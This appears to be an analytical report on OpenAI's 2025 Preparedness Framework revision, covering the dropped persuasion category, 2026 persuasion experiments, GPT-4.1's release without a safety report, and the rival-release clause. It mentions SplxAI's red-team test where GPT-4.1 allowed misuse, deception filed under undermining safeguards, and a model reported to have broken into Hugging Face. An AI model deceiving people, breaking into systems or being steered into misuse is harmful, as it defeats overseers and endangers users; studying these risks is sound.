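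So OpenAI moved two risks to the Research Categories because of poor tests and vague threat models, but removed persuasion, which had similar problems, from the framework entirely. The fairest explanation is that OpenAI reserved the Research Categories for areas where it believed new preparatory work was needed, and it already had other staff and policies dealing with persuasion.

### Rules and monitoring instead of tests

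OpenAI's alternative includes its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also limits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. It also argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

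This approach fits a difference between persuasion and biology. A would-be poisoner might need only a few good answers, so OpenAI has to block them in advance. Someone trying to sway an election needs a huge number of messages or conversations, which investigators can look for. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good, and researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

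There is also some evidence that rules for models work. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would comply with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models complied with almost none of these requests, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. This is a success for OpenAI's approach, but the test covered extreme subjects, and most political manipulation is less extreme.

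The approach depends on OpenAI seeing what people do with its models. OpenAI cannot monitor people who run its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on their own computers, and the new framework gave the company no reason to test whether hostile fine-tuning could make that model dangerously persuasive.

Zvi accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI could deal with persuasion at the Medium level. He did not think they could deal with it at High or Critical, because no public education campaign prepares people for a system that can convince almost anyone. He thought a preparedness framework should track dangers before they become serious, so manageable current problems did not justify ending the tracking of persuasion.

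Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "downgrading deception" was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but the article reports no evidence of that. He was partly wrong about deception. In 2023, OpenAI included deception and social engineering in its persuasion category. In 2025, it kept both as Research topics, with deception under undermining safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy. It mainly dropped the risk of one person using a model to manipulate others.

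Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI and to people under authoritarian governments. This is largely an objection to the definition of severe harm, which treats deaths and injuries the same regardless of who suffers them. But her examples might still meet that definition, because OpenAI did not require the harm to happen in a single event. If a model with 500 million users gravely injured one in every 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. Any deaths would also meet the requirement that the harm be "irremediable".

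### The 2026 persuasion experiments

Much better evidence on persuasion appeared in June 2026. It tests some of the arguments for leaving persuasion out, though it cannot show what OpenAI should have known in April 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

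The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had time to prepare and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI beat them by another 4.6 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

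In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

These findings weaken two arguments for excluding persuasion. Researchers can measure persuasion with real people and real decisions. The findings also strengthen the case that the risk is net new, because no human can write at that speed to thousands of people at once. And they count against relying on society to solve the problem. If audiences cannot spot false claims, accuracy depends mainly on the companies that build and deploy the models, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue. Labels may not help much either, since earlier research they cite found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

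The experiments do not show severe harm. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the models had clearly passed Medium, which meant persuading about as well as a typical person. They had not been shown to reach High, which required the persuasiveness of a "country-wide change agent", a higher bar than matching a champion debater. They were further still from Critical, which required persuading "almost anyone" to act against their own interest. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, which is impressive but is not "almost anyone", and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

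Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This supports the view that persuasion is often neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

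But a temporary change of opinion can have permanent results if it comes just before a vote. Suppose each point on the scale meant that 1% of the people reached switched sides, a generous assumption since policy opinions are not votes. To move the margin between two candidates by one percentage point, a campaign would need to reach about 26% of voters many months before the election, but only about 4% just before it. In a country with 50 million voters, 4% is 2 million conversations. The participants were paid for their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters would probably not give a stranger that much time. OpenAI would also have a good chance of noticing that many conversations on its own servers, but not if the campaign ran an open-weight model elsewhere.

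## Why did GPT-4.1 come out the day before with no safety report?

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, as a spokesperson told TechCrunch, it "is not a frontier model". That description was defensible because stronger models existed, and the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework would probably have exempted GPT-4.1 too. But OpenAI had published reports for models of similar ability, and the results it released for GPT-4.1 a month later did not cover the dangers the framework is meant to catch.

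### How strong GPT-4.1 was

OpenAI built GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, for coding and for long inputs. GPT-4.1 could take in about eight times as much text as GPT-4o and cost 26% less for a typical query. OpenAI also planned to withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API that July because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost.

The launch announcement included these scores, with o1 and o3-mini set to reason at length:

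| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the five at software repairs but well behind the reasoning models in science and mathematics. It didn't lead the industry in coding either. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had left out Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly scored 70% on the same software test.

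These scores support OpenAI's description, but they also make that description hard to reconcile with the company's earlier practice. In its post of 15 April, OpenAI counted o3-mini and GPT-4.5 among the frontier releases for which it had published findings, and GPT-4.1 beat both at software repairs. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models, so a lack of new danger had not previously stopped OpenAI from publishing.

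There is a reasonable argument for treating GPT-4.5 differently. OpenAI called it an experiment with a "large, compute-intensive model", and the abilities of an unusually large model are hard to predict before testing. A cheaper model trained mainly to write better code is less likely to surprise its developers. But OpenAI did not make this argument at the launch.

### Testing, reviewing and publishing

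OpenAI set different conditions for when it must test a model, submit the results to the SAG and publish them, so a missing report does not show that it skipped its tests.

| Duty | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | As often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability | Every covered release |
| Submit results to the SAG | In a monthly report, with a case for any proposed change to the scorecard | In a Capabilities Report for every covered model |
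| Publish | No duty to publish results for each release | For "major deployments" |

GPT-4.1 came out a day before OpenAI announced the new Preparedness Framework, while the 2023 version was still in force. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* mistakenly calls it the first model OpenAI released after the announcement. The first models launched under the new rules were o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's system card for them.

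The 2023 version of the framework did not limit testing to frontier models. OpenAI's announcement at the time, which Zvi quoted, was narrower: "We will evaluate all our frontier models." Under the framework's wording, GPT-4.1 needed testing, because a gain of 21 percentage points in software repairs is hardly trivial. Coding also mattered to the model autonomy category, where well-specified coding tasks were one way to reach a Medium rating.

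The 2023 Preparedness Framework mentioned system cards as one of OpenAI's existing safety practices, but required only that the board and employees be able to see the company's reports and decisions. OpenAI could therefore have tested GPT-4.1 and reported the results only internally without breaking the framework. The launch announcement covers performance and prices but not dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't make clear whether OpenAI did that testing and reporting.

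### Whether the 2025 version would have covered it

When CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework. OpenAI published that framework after it launched the model, so the passages cannot by themselves justify releasing it without a safety report. They do show how OpenAI would treat a similar model now.

Under the 2025 version, a release is covered if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. OpenAI gave four examples of covered releases, and GPT-4.1 fits none of them neatly:

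- **A frontier model released outside the company.** OpenAI offered o1 and o3 as examples but did not define the term. It had already said that GPT-4.1 was not one.
- **An agentic system that substantially advances the frontier.** OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as much better at powering agents, but left developers to build the agents themselves.
- **A significant change in how people can use an existing model.** Much longer inputs might count as a significant new feature if GPT-4.1 were an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI presented it as a new model.
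- **An update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".** A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. The gain in coding was significant, but OpenAI had trained for it, so it was probably not unexpected.

Oddly, under the last example, a large improvement that OpenAI planned may count for less than a smaller one that surprised it. Read alone, the example would also let improvements build up. Suppose a model scores 60 on some scale of danger and the High threshold is 100. Five updates of 7 points each would take it to 95, though each might look insignificant compared with the previous version.

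The general test is better because OpenAI has to compare the model with the threshold instead of with its predecessor. GPT-4.1 would probably have been exempt under that test. Even o3, a stronger model overall that OpenAI released two days later, was below High, so GPT-4.1 would have needed some dangerous skill that o3 lacked to reach it. The most likely candidate is its ability to handle long inputs, since a model that can read a whole codebase at once might find flaws that others miss. But GPT-4.1 merely matched o1 on one of OpenAI's harder tests of reasoning over long inputs, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 reached High.

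A launch on 16 April would therefore probably have produced no report either. The 2023 wording required tests because of GPT-4.1's gain in coding, but the 2025 wording let OpenAI skip them if it decided that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. OpenAI also did not promise to publish the SAG's decisions on doubtful cases.

### Cheap tests and no results

The lack of a safety report for GPT-4.1 fits poorly with OpenAI's case for automated tests. The tests were meant for releases like GPT-4.1, an improved model that arrived soon after the last one. If the tests were quick to run, OpenAI could have run them on GPT-4.1 and published the scores in a short table.

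A system card takes more work than running tests. Experts also have to attack the model, interpret its scores and check what the company says about them. OpenAI could reasonably save that work for models that might be dangerous and publish shorter reports for the rest, but this does not explain why it published no safety results at all when it launched GPT-4.1.

Automated tests would also have helped with a weakness in the new scope rule. OpenAI has to judge whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching High before it knows the model's test scores. That judgement is fairly safe when OpenAI has already tested a stronger model, but less safe when the new model has an unusual mix of skills. A quick run of the automated tests would give OpenAI scores to base the judgement on.

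OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May 2025, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote on X that GPT-4.1 added no new kind of input or output, such as sound, and no new way of interacting with the model. He also said it was not more intelligent than o3, so its safety considerations differed from those of a frontier model.

Heidecke's comparison with o3 is a good reason to think GPT-4.1 was below High, but it came late as an explanation for the missing report. Customers could not yet use o3 when GPT-4.1 came out, and for two days the public had no safety report on either GPT-4.1 or o3, the stronger model that supposedly made a GPT-4.1 report unnecessary.

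On 14 May, OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website where it publishes some of its safety results and updates them periodically. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 among the models included. The Hub gave customers information they had lacked for a month, and it shows that OpenAI could publish a model's safety results without writing a full system card.

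But at its launch the Hub covered only harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), hallucinations and the instruction hierarchy, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025). The instruction hierarchy concerns which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, for example when a user asks for something the developer has forbidden. None of the four measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network or speed up AI research, which are the capabilities that matter most for the framework.

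OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* covers a family of models, including a successor to GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the April models. It focuses on the two main models and puts evaluations of others in an appendix. OpenAI could have covered GPT-4.1 in a similar appendix to the o3 card, two days after GPT-4.1 launched.

### The argument over "frontier"

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser chatbot. It gave the chatbot 11 security rules and reused instructions it had written for GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow intentional misuse.

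Part of the difference may come from the instructions. OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 could take prompts more literally than earlier models, so a rule that GPT-4o applied broadly might need to be spelled out for GPT-4.1. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, told CyberScoop that it was hard to explain to the model that it must not do "anything else". Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not fix this and sometimes made it worse. Writing new instructions from scratch worked better but took his team four to five hours.

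Testing GPT-4.1 with instructions written for another model puts it at a disadvantage, and SplxAI sells this kind of testing. The test is still realistic, because many businesses would switch models and keep their old instructions. Jurinčić expected GPT-4.1 to be widely used because OpenAI had advertised it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o. He said OpenAI's distinction "doesn't make much sense to me".

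His objection is about how many people a model reaches, while OpenAI was talking about how capable it is. A widely used model can cause a lot of ordinary trouble without being able to help anyone kill thousands of people. The 2025 framework was not meant to cover financial chatbots that go off topic. But system cards usually cover both kinds of problem, so when OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, customers also lost information about everyday failures.

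"Frontier" had no settled meaning either. The spokesperson referred CyberScoop to a 2023 post in which OpenAI reserved certain safety work for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". By that standard, a model that only matched its best rival would be exempt from the work. Yet OpenAI's April post described o3-mini, a small model, as a frontier release. If OpenAI uses the word this loosely, it can include or exclude most models near the top of its range.

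Steven Adler and Miranda Bogen both criticized OpenAI's safety practices that month, but for different reasons. Bogen accused AI companies of cutting corners by shortening their tests. Adler objected to OpenAI dropping its promise about fine-tuned models, which is a separate matter from whether GPT-4.1 was a refined version of an older model. He thought dropping a promise was better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, but he wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off". That criticism also applies to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI explained its view of the model only after releasing it.

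### What the law would require in 2026

Whether a model like GPT-4.1 would legally need a safety report in 2026 depends largely on how much computation its developer used to train it. OpenAI noted in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the legal rules use compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the developer's safety report goes mainly to regulators.

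OpenAI did not say in the launch announcement how much computation it had used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether either threshold would apply. If the model was above California's threshold, OpenAI would have to publish a report even if it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. If the model was below that threshold, OpenAI could release it in California without a report, however well the model wrote code.

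## Why did the new version appear the day before o3?

OpenAI has not explained the date. Most likely, it had been revising the framework since at least early February and wanted the new version in force for its next major launch, which turned out to be o3. The old rules would probably have allowed that launch too. Bad press may have affected the exact day, but it came too late to have prompted the rewrite. Competition probably mattered only because it affected when o3 launched.

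In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI called the models' release the first launch under Version 2, so it had to publish Version 2 by the launch date, 16 April.

### How late OpenAI was still drafting

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), dated 7 February, is the first public sign of the revision. It describes a new version as already in progress but restates the old release rule as the one "currently" in force, so OpenAI had not yet changed that rule.

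The project may date back to September 2024, when the board's Safety and Security Committee recommended that OpenAI unify its safety frameworks and set clear criteria for launches. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI resolves the committee's safety concerns, so OpenAI had some reason to act on its recommendations. But nothing public shows that the committee asked for a new framework before o3.

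The documents that OpenAI cited in the new version show roughly when it wrote different parts.

| Document cited | Where OpenAI cited it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, first edition | Change log, on persuasion | May 2024 |
| System cards for o1 and Operator | Example of a biology test | December 2024 and January 2025 |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Footnote on the five criteria | February 2025 |
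| Model Spec, later edition | Explanation for removing persuasion | 12 February 2025 |
| Study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being | Explanation for removing persuasion | 21 March 2025 |

The passage on biology tests probably dates from January or February, because it cites the o1 and Operator cards but not the deep research card of 25 February, which has a much longer section on biology. OpenAI finished its explanation for removing persuasion later, since the explanation cites a study from 21 March. That later date fits the deep research card, in which OpenAI was still reconsidering its approach to persuasion.

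Links are imperfect evidence because an editor can add a new link to an old paragraph. The change log also still links to the 2024 edition of the Model Spec, although the main text uses the 2025 one. The study shows that OpenAI was still working on the text on or after 21 March, but it doesn't show when OpenAI stopped.

A few mistakes suggest that OpenAI finished the new version in a hurry. In an appendix, the definition of "value alignment" appears twice in a row, the first time in the entry for a different safeguard. The description of the SAG still refers to "catastrophic risk", the term OpenAI had replaced with "severe harm". Documents written without time pressure contain such mistakes too, so this is only weak evidence.

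OpenAI also named o3 twice in the new version. The threshold for AI self-improvement uses the step from o1 to o3 as a measure of progress, and another passage gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models "that we plan to deploy externally". OpenAI had announced o3 in December, so the name alone is weak evidence of when it wrote either passage.

The second mention is more informative because OpenAI's plans for o3 changed twice. On 12 February, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would no longer release o3 as a separate model and would build it into GPT-5. On 4 April, he announced that o3 and o4-mini would come out after all, probably within a couple of weeks. The example therefore matches OpenAI's public plans before 12 February and after 4 April, but not in between. It could have been written in an early draft or added in the final edit.

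Altman's second announcement also meant that OpenAI had about two weeks to finish the new framework if it wanted it to apply to o3. Until then, its next flagship was going to be GPT-5, which was still months away, and OpenAI had promised the framework only for "later this year".

### Changes in who was responsible

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since July 2024, left that role about three weeks before the new version appeared. He announced on LinkedIn on 14 April that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, and Garrison Lovely then reported the move in his newsletter, Obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson told Lovely that Candela had been "really closely involved in preparing the successor to the preparedness framework".

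According to the spokesperson, Sandhini Agarwal had led the SAG for two months, and OpenAI had put it in charge of all governance of safety decisions. Several teams now handled the rest of the preparedness work, which covered capabilities, tests and safeguards.

| Approximate date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | OpenAI announces that it is revising the framework |
| Mid-February | Agarwal begins leading the SAG |
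| 21 March | Date of the study cited in the new version |
| 24 March | Candela moves to the healthcare team |
| 4 April | Altman announces that o3 will come out after all |
| 15 April | OpenAI publishes the new version |

These dates fit either an orderly handover, in which Candela left once most of the drafting was done, or a reorganisation that removed him before he had finished. He was the second head of preparedness to move without an announcement from OpenAI, after Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. A former senior employee told Lovely that Mądry's removal was especially alarming because nobody else in a safety-focused role there had any real power. Nobody has published evidence that Candela objected to the new version.

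The reorganisation gave OpenAI a practical reason to replace the old text. The 2023 version assigned many of the framework's duties to the Preparedness team, including running the tests, updating the scorecard and managing safety drills. By April 2025, that team had no head and other teams had taken over its work. The 2025 version assigns no duties to a Preparedness team. OpenAI did not list this among its reasons for the update, but it would have been awkward to launch a flagship model under rules that described an organisation it had already dismantled.

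OpenAI created the SAG in the 2023 version, although Lovely wrote that the new version "introduces" it. He was right that the new version does not name the committee's members.

### Ready for the next major launch

If the new framework was nearly finished, OpenAI had good reasons to start using it at a major launch. If it had rated o3, its best model, under the 2023 version and switched a month later, users would have struggled to compare o3 with its successors. Publishing the rules before the first model they cover is also better for accountability than publishing them afterwards.

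The o3 card shows that OpenAI had been using the new rules internally for some time before it published them. OpenAI organised the card around the three new Tracked Categories, and the SAG had already judged both models against the new definition of High. OpenAI could hardly have done all that work between the afternoon of 15 April and the launch the next day. It has not said when its leadership adopted Version 2, but this was no later than the publication date.

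The card also uses some wording from the old rules. OpenAI described cybersecurity in almost the same words as in 2023 and wrote that helping novices create a biological threat would cross its "high risk threshold", although the new levels measure capability rather than risk. This suggests that OpenAI adapted an existing template while the rules were changing.

A launch deadline explains why OpenAI published by 16 April, but not why it waited until the day before the launch. The simplest explanation is that the text was not ready earlier. Because OpenAI waited, nobody outside the company could comment on the new thresholds before it applied them to its most powerful model. OpenAI could have avoided this by publishing a draft in February or March.

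A more serious concern about the overlap is that OpenAI tested o3 throughout its training, so it had o3's results while it was rewriting the thresholds. It could have set a threshold just above o3's scores, either on purpose or because a company finds it hard to believe that a model it knows well is dangerous. One way to check is to apply the thresholds OpenAI wrote in 2023, before o3 existed, to o3's results.

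### Would the old rules have blocked o3?

If the 2023 rules would have blocked o3, OpenAI had a commercial motive for replacing them the day before its release. Under those rules, OpenAI could release a model only if the model scored Medium or below in every category after safeguards were applied. The table compares shortened versions of the old High thresholds with the evidence OpenAI published.

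| Category | High in the 2023 version | Closest evidence on o3 | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Create valuable attacks on hardened targets alone, or carry out such operations from a detailed strategy | Broke into a simple emulated network only when given part of the code | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training create a threat | Close to helping novices with known biological threats; no results on new ones | Medium, but uncertain |
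| Persuasion | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | None published | Probably Medium |
| Model autonomy | Complete open-ended, novel research tasks in a working AI codebase | Reproduced 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI's staff | Medium |

The best evidence that the old rules would have allowed o3 is that OpenAI released deep research, a product built on an early version of o3, under those rules two months before the rewrite. In February, OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four categories of the 2023 rules. The finished o3 was a later, different model, so its ratings could have been higher.

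OpenAI's summaries in the o3 card also resemble the old definitions of Medium. On biology, OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts with known threats but that this risk was limited, which closely follows the 2023 definition of Medium and the reason OpenAI gave for it. It also wrote that o3 could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks", and that ability was one of the old ways for a model to qualify as Medium in autonomy.

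The 2023 cybersecurity threshold was in one way easier to reach than the new one, because a model could be rated High if it carried out a complete operation after someone gave it a detailed strategy. On OpenAI's emulated network, o3 failed when given a rough plan and succeeded when given part of the solution code. A detailed strategy would be more help than the plan but less than the code, and OpenAI did not report testing o3 with one.

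However, the old threshold also required hard targets. OpenAI's example of a valuable attack was taking over an iPhone without the victim clicking on anything. The shop OpenAI emulated had a server with no login and a website with a known flaw. Even if o3 had broken into the shop with a detailed strategy, it would not have reached High.

Under the 2023 framework, a model was High for biology if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of worse threats to come. In 2025, OpenAI removed this criterion from High and kept only a stricter form of it under Critical, which requires the new threat to be "highly dangerous". Being able to help an expert create a weak new threat therefore no longer makes a model High.

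OpenAI published no results on this ability for o3, so readers of the card cannot rule out that o3 would have been rated High under the old rules. The earlier rating of deep research makes that unlikely. Still, this is the clearest case of OpenAI loosening a threshold without publishing the evidence needed to tell whether the change mattered for o3.

A High rating in biology might not have stopped the launch. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI planned to release "consistently refuse all operational planning steps" on its long biology questions. Under the old method, those refusals would have lowered the models' scores with safeguards in place. OpenAI would have had to tighten its security, but it could probably have released the models.

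The old rules were most likely to block a model like o3 in the autonomy category, because safeguards do not stop a model from doing ordinary programming. The launch version of o3 scored 44% on the test of code changes with its safeguards on. If that level of ability had counted as High before safeguards, it would also have counted as High after them.

Each task in the test of code changes by OpenAI staff specified the change required, whereas the old High threshold was about open-ended, novel tasks. On PaperBench, the closest test of such tasks, o3 did poorly. But OpenAI's 2023 example of a High task was also a code change by its own staff, for training a new model to edit code better, and the old threshold did not specify a success rate. Someone might therefore argue that a model that reproduces 44% of the staff's changes "can" do the work.

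The new High threshold for AI self-improvement is probably harder to reach than the old one for autonomy. A model must now help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good engineer would, whereas in 2023 doing a few significant tasks might have been enough. OpenAI also weakened the consequences of a High rating. Under the 2023 version, it could not release a model that was still rated High for autonomy after safeguards. In the 2025 version, the only specific safeguard it lists for a model rated High in AI self-improvement is tighter security.

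That gave OpenAI more freedom with later models that are better at research, which is a better argument for a commercial motive than anything in o3's results. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman noticed a related gap, which is that cybersecurity is the only category where a High rating triggers safeguards against misaligned models. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI suggested that a model rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category should have a report on such safeguards, but only as a "potential response" to progress in long-range autonomy.

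The old version would also have required work that does not appear in the o3 card. OpenAI published no persuasion results for o3 and reported no independent audit of its ratings. It described training "helpful-only" versions of the model, but not versions trained for each kind of misuse. By changing the rules first, OpenAI avoided launching its flagship in visible conflict with several of its own promises.

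This was convenient, but probably not essential. OpenAI already had persuasion tests and had run them on deep research in February, so it could have repeated them for o3. It had also launched earlier models without showing that it had kept its promises on audits and fine-tuning, so it had little reason to expect the same gaps to delay o3.

### Did bad press decide the day?

OpenAI had a difficult few days before it published the framework. On Friday 11 April, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time. On Monday, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and Candela announced his move. Altman had also faced questions about safety in an interview at the TED conference, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

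Lovely then contacted OpenAI on Tuesday about Candela, and the company published the new framework shortly afterwards, around noon. When he asked about the Financial Times report, the spokesperson referred him to the new document. So OpenAI used the framework to answer its critics, whether or not it had planned to.

But OpenAI could not have produced the framework in response to them. There was only one full working day between the Financial Times report and publication. The document is 21 pages long, and OpenAI's rules required the SAG to review it before leadership approved it. OpenAI had announced the revision two months before the report, and it must have started preparing the o3 card under the new rules before Lovely got in touch.

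Bad press could still have affected the exact day. OpenAI could have published the framework together with o3 on 16 April, and publishing it a day earlier gave the company something to show reporters. Lovely's questions might have moved publication forward by a few hours. However, Agarwal also gave Axios an interview for an article that appeared the same day, which suggests OpenAI had planned at least some of the publicity.

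A public relations strategy is hard to infer from the date alone. Publishing the day before o3 gave the framework a day of attention on its own, which would fit an attempt to get good publicity, but it also meant that a much bigger story would soon replace it, which would fit an attempt to bury unpopular changes. A publishing schedule or an embargoed press invitation from before 11 April would show that OpenAI had chosen the date before the bad press began.

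OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, under the old version of the framework. Some coverage put the release a day later, on the same day as the new version. In an article dated 16 April, Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had released the model "yesterday".

### The clause on rivals' releases

The new version mentions competition most clearly in a section called "Marginal risk", which covers what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. For example, blocking a terrorist's request on OpenAI's model prevents less harm if the terrorist can already get the same help from a rival model that lacks such safeguards.

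OpenAI can then lower the safeguards it requires for the capability in question, but only under these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened as described.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

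Goldman and Kahn misleadingly reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is about how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, and OpenAI does not need a rival to release a Critical model before it does. A rival's release also would not have released OpenAI from its promise to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, because OpenAI had not yet set a safeguard standard that it could lower.

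The article quoted OpenAI's statement in a blog post that it "may adjust our requirements" but left out the conditions, which OpenAI listed in the next sentence.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure governed its decisions.

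OpenAI had anticipated Tegmark's objection. It wrote that it would stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". How well this works depends on whether the rival has the same clause. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires an 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with a 3. OpenAI could then drop to just above 3, if it judged that the overall risk would barely change. A rival with the same clause could not cite OpenAI's drop to go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. But a rival without the clause could drop to 1, and OpenAI could then drop to just above 1.

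The clause therefore prevents a race only between companies that adopt it. When a competitor is careless, the main limit on OpenAI is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition. Once a dangerous model is widely available, each additional model may seem to add little risk, even if several together add a lot.

Marcus was right that OpenAI can change its commitments, but it could already do so in 2023. OpenAI called both versions living documents, and its leadership can amend them. An exception that requires a public admission constrains OpenAI more than a quiet amendment would. His complaint applies better to voluntary frameworks in general than to this clause.

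A less noticed passage is more concerning. When the SAG decides whether the safeguards on any High or Critical model are sufficient, its factors include "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have released and the safeguards on them. OpenAI did not attach the clause's conditions to this factor. The committee could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival had released a similar model, without OpenAI having to acknowledge publicly that it had lowered its requirements.

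There is no known case of OpenAI using the clause. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used it openly. It doesn't show how often the SAG has taken rivals' models into account in its ordinary decisions. When OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices in August 2026, it attributed them to two of its own models, Astra and the one that had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

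### Competition and the launch date

The clause cannot explain why the new version came out before o3. It applies only when a rival has released a High or Critical model, and matters only if OpenAI has one too. The SAG had found o3 below High in every category, so OpenAI had no safeguards requirement to relax.

Competition may still have determined when o3 came out. Lovely noted that many people considered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the most capable model on the market that April, and that Google had not published a safety report for it. OpenAI had an incentive to respond with its strongest model instead of waiting months for GPT-5.

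Altman gave other reasons for the change of plan. He said OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had expected, had found it harder than expected to combine everything into one model, and needed enough computing capacity to meet demand. These reasons are plausible, but they do not rule out pressure from Google. If that pressure did bring o3's launch forward, it also brought forward the deadline for a framework that OpenAI was already writing.
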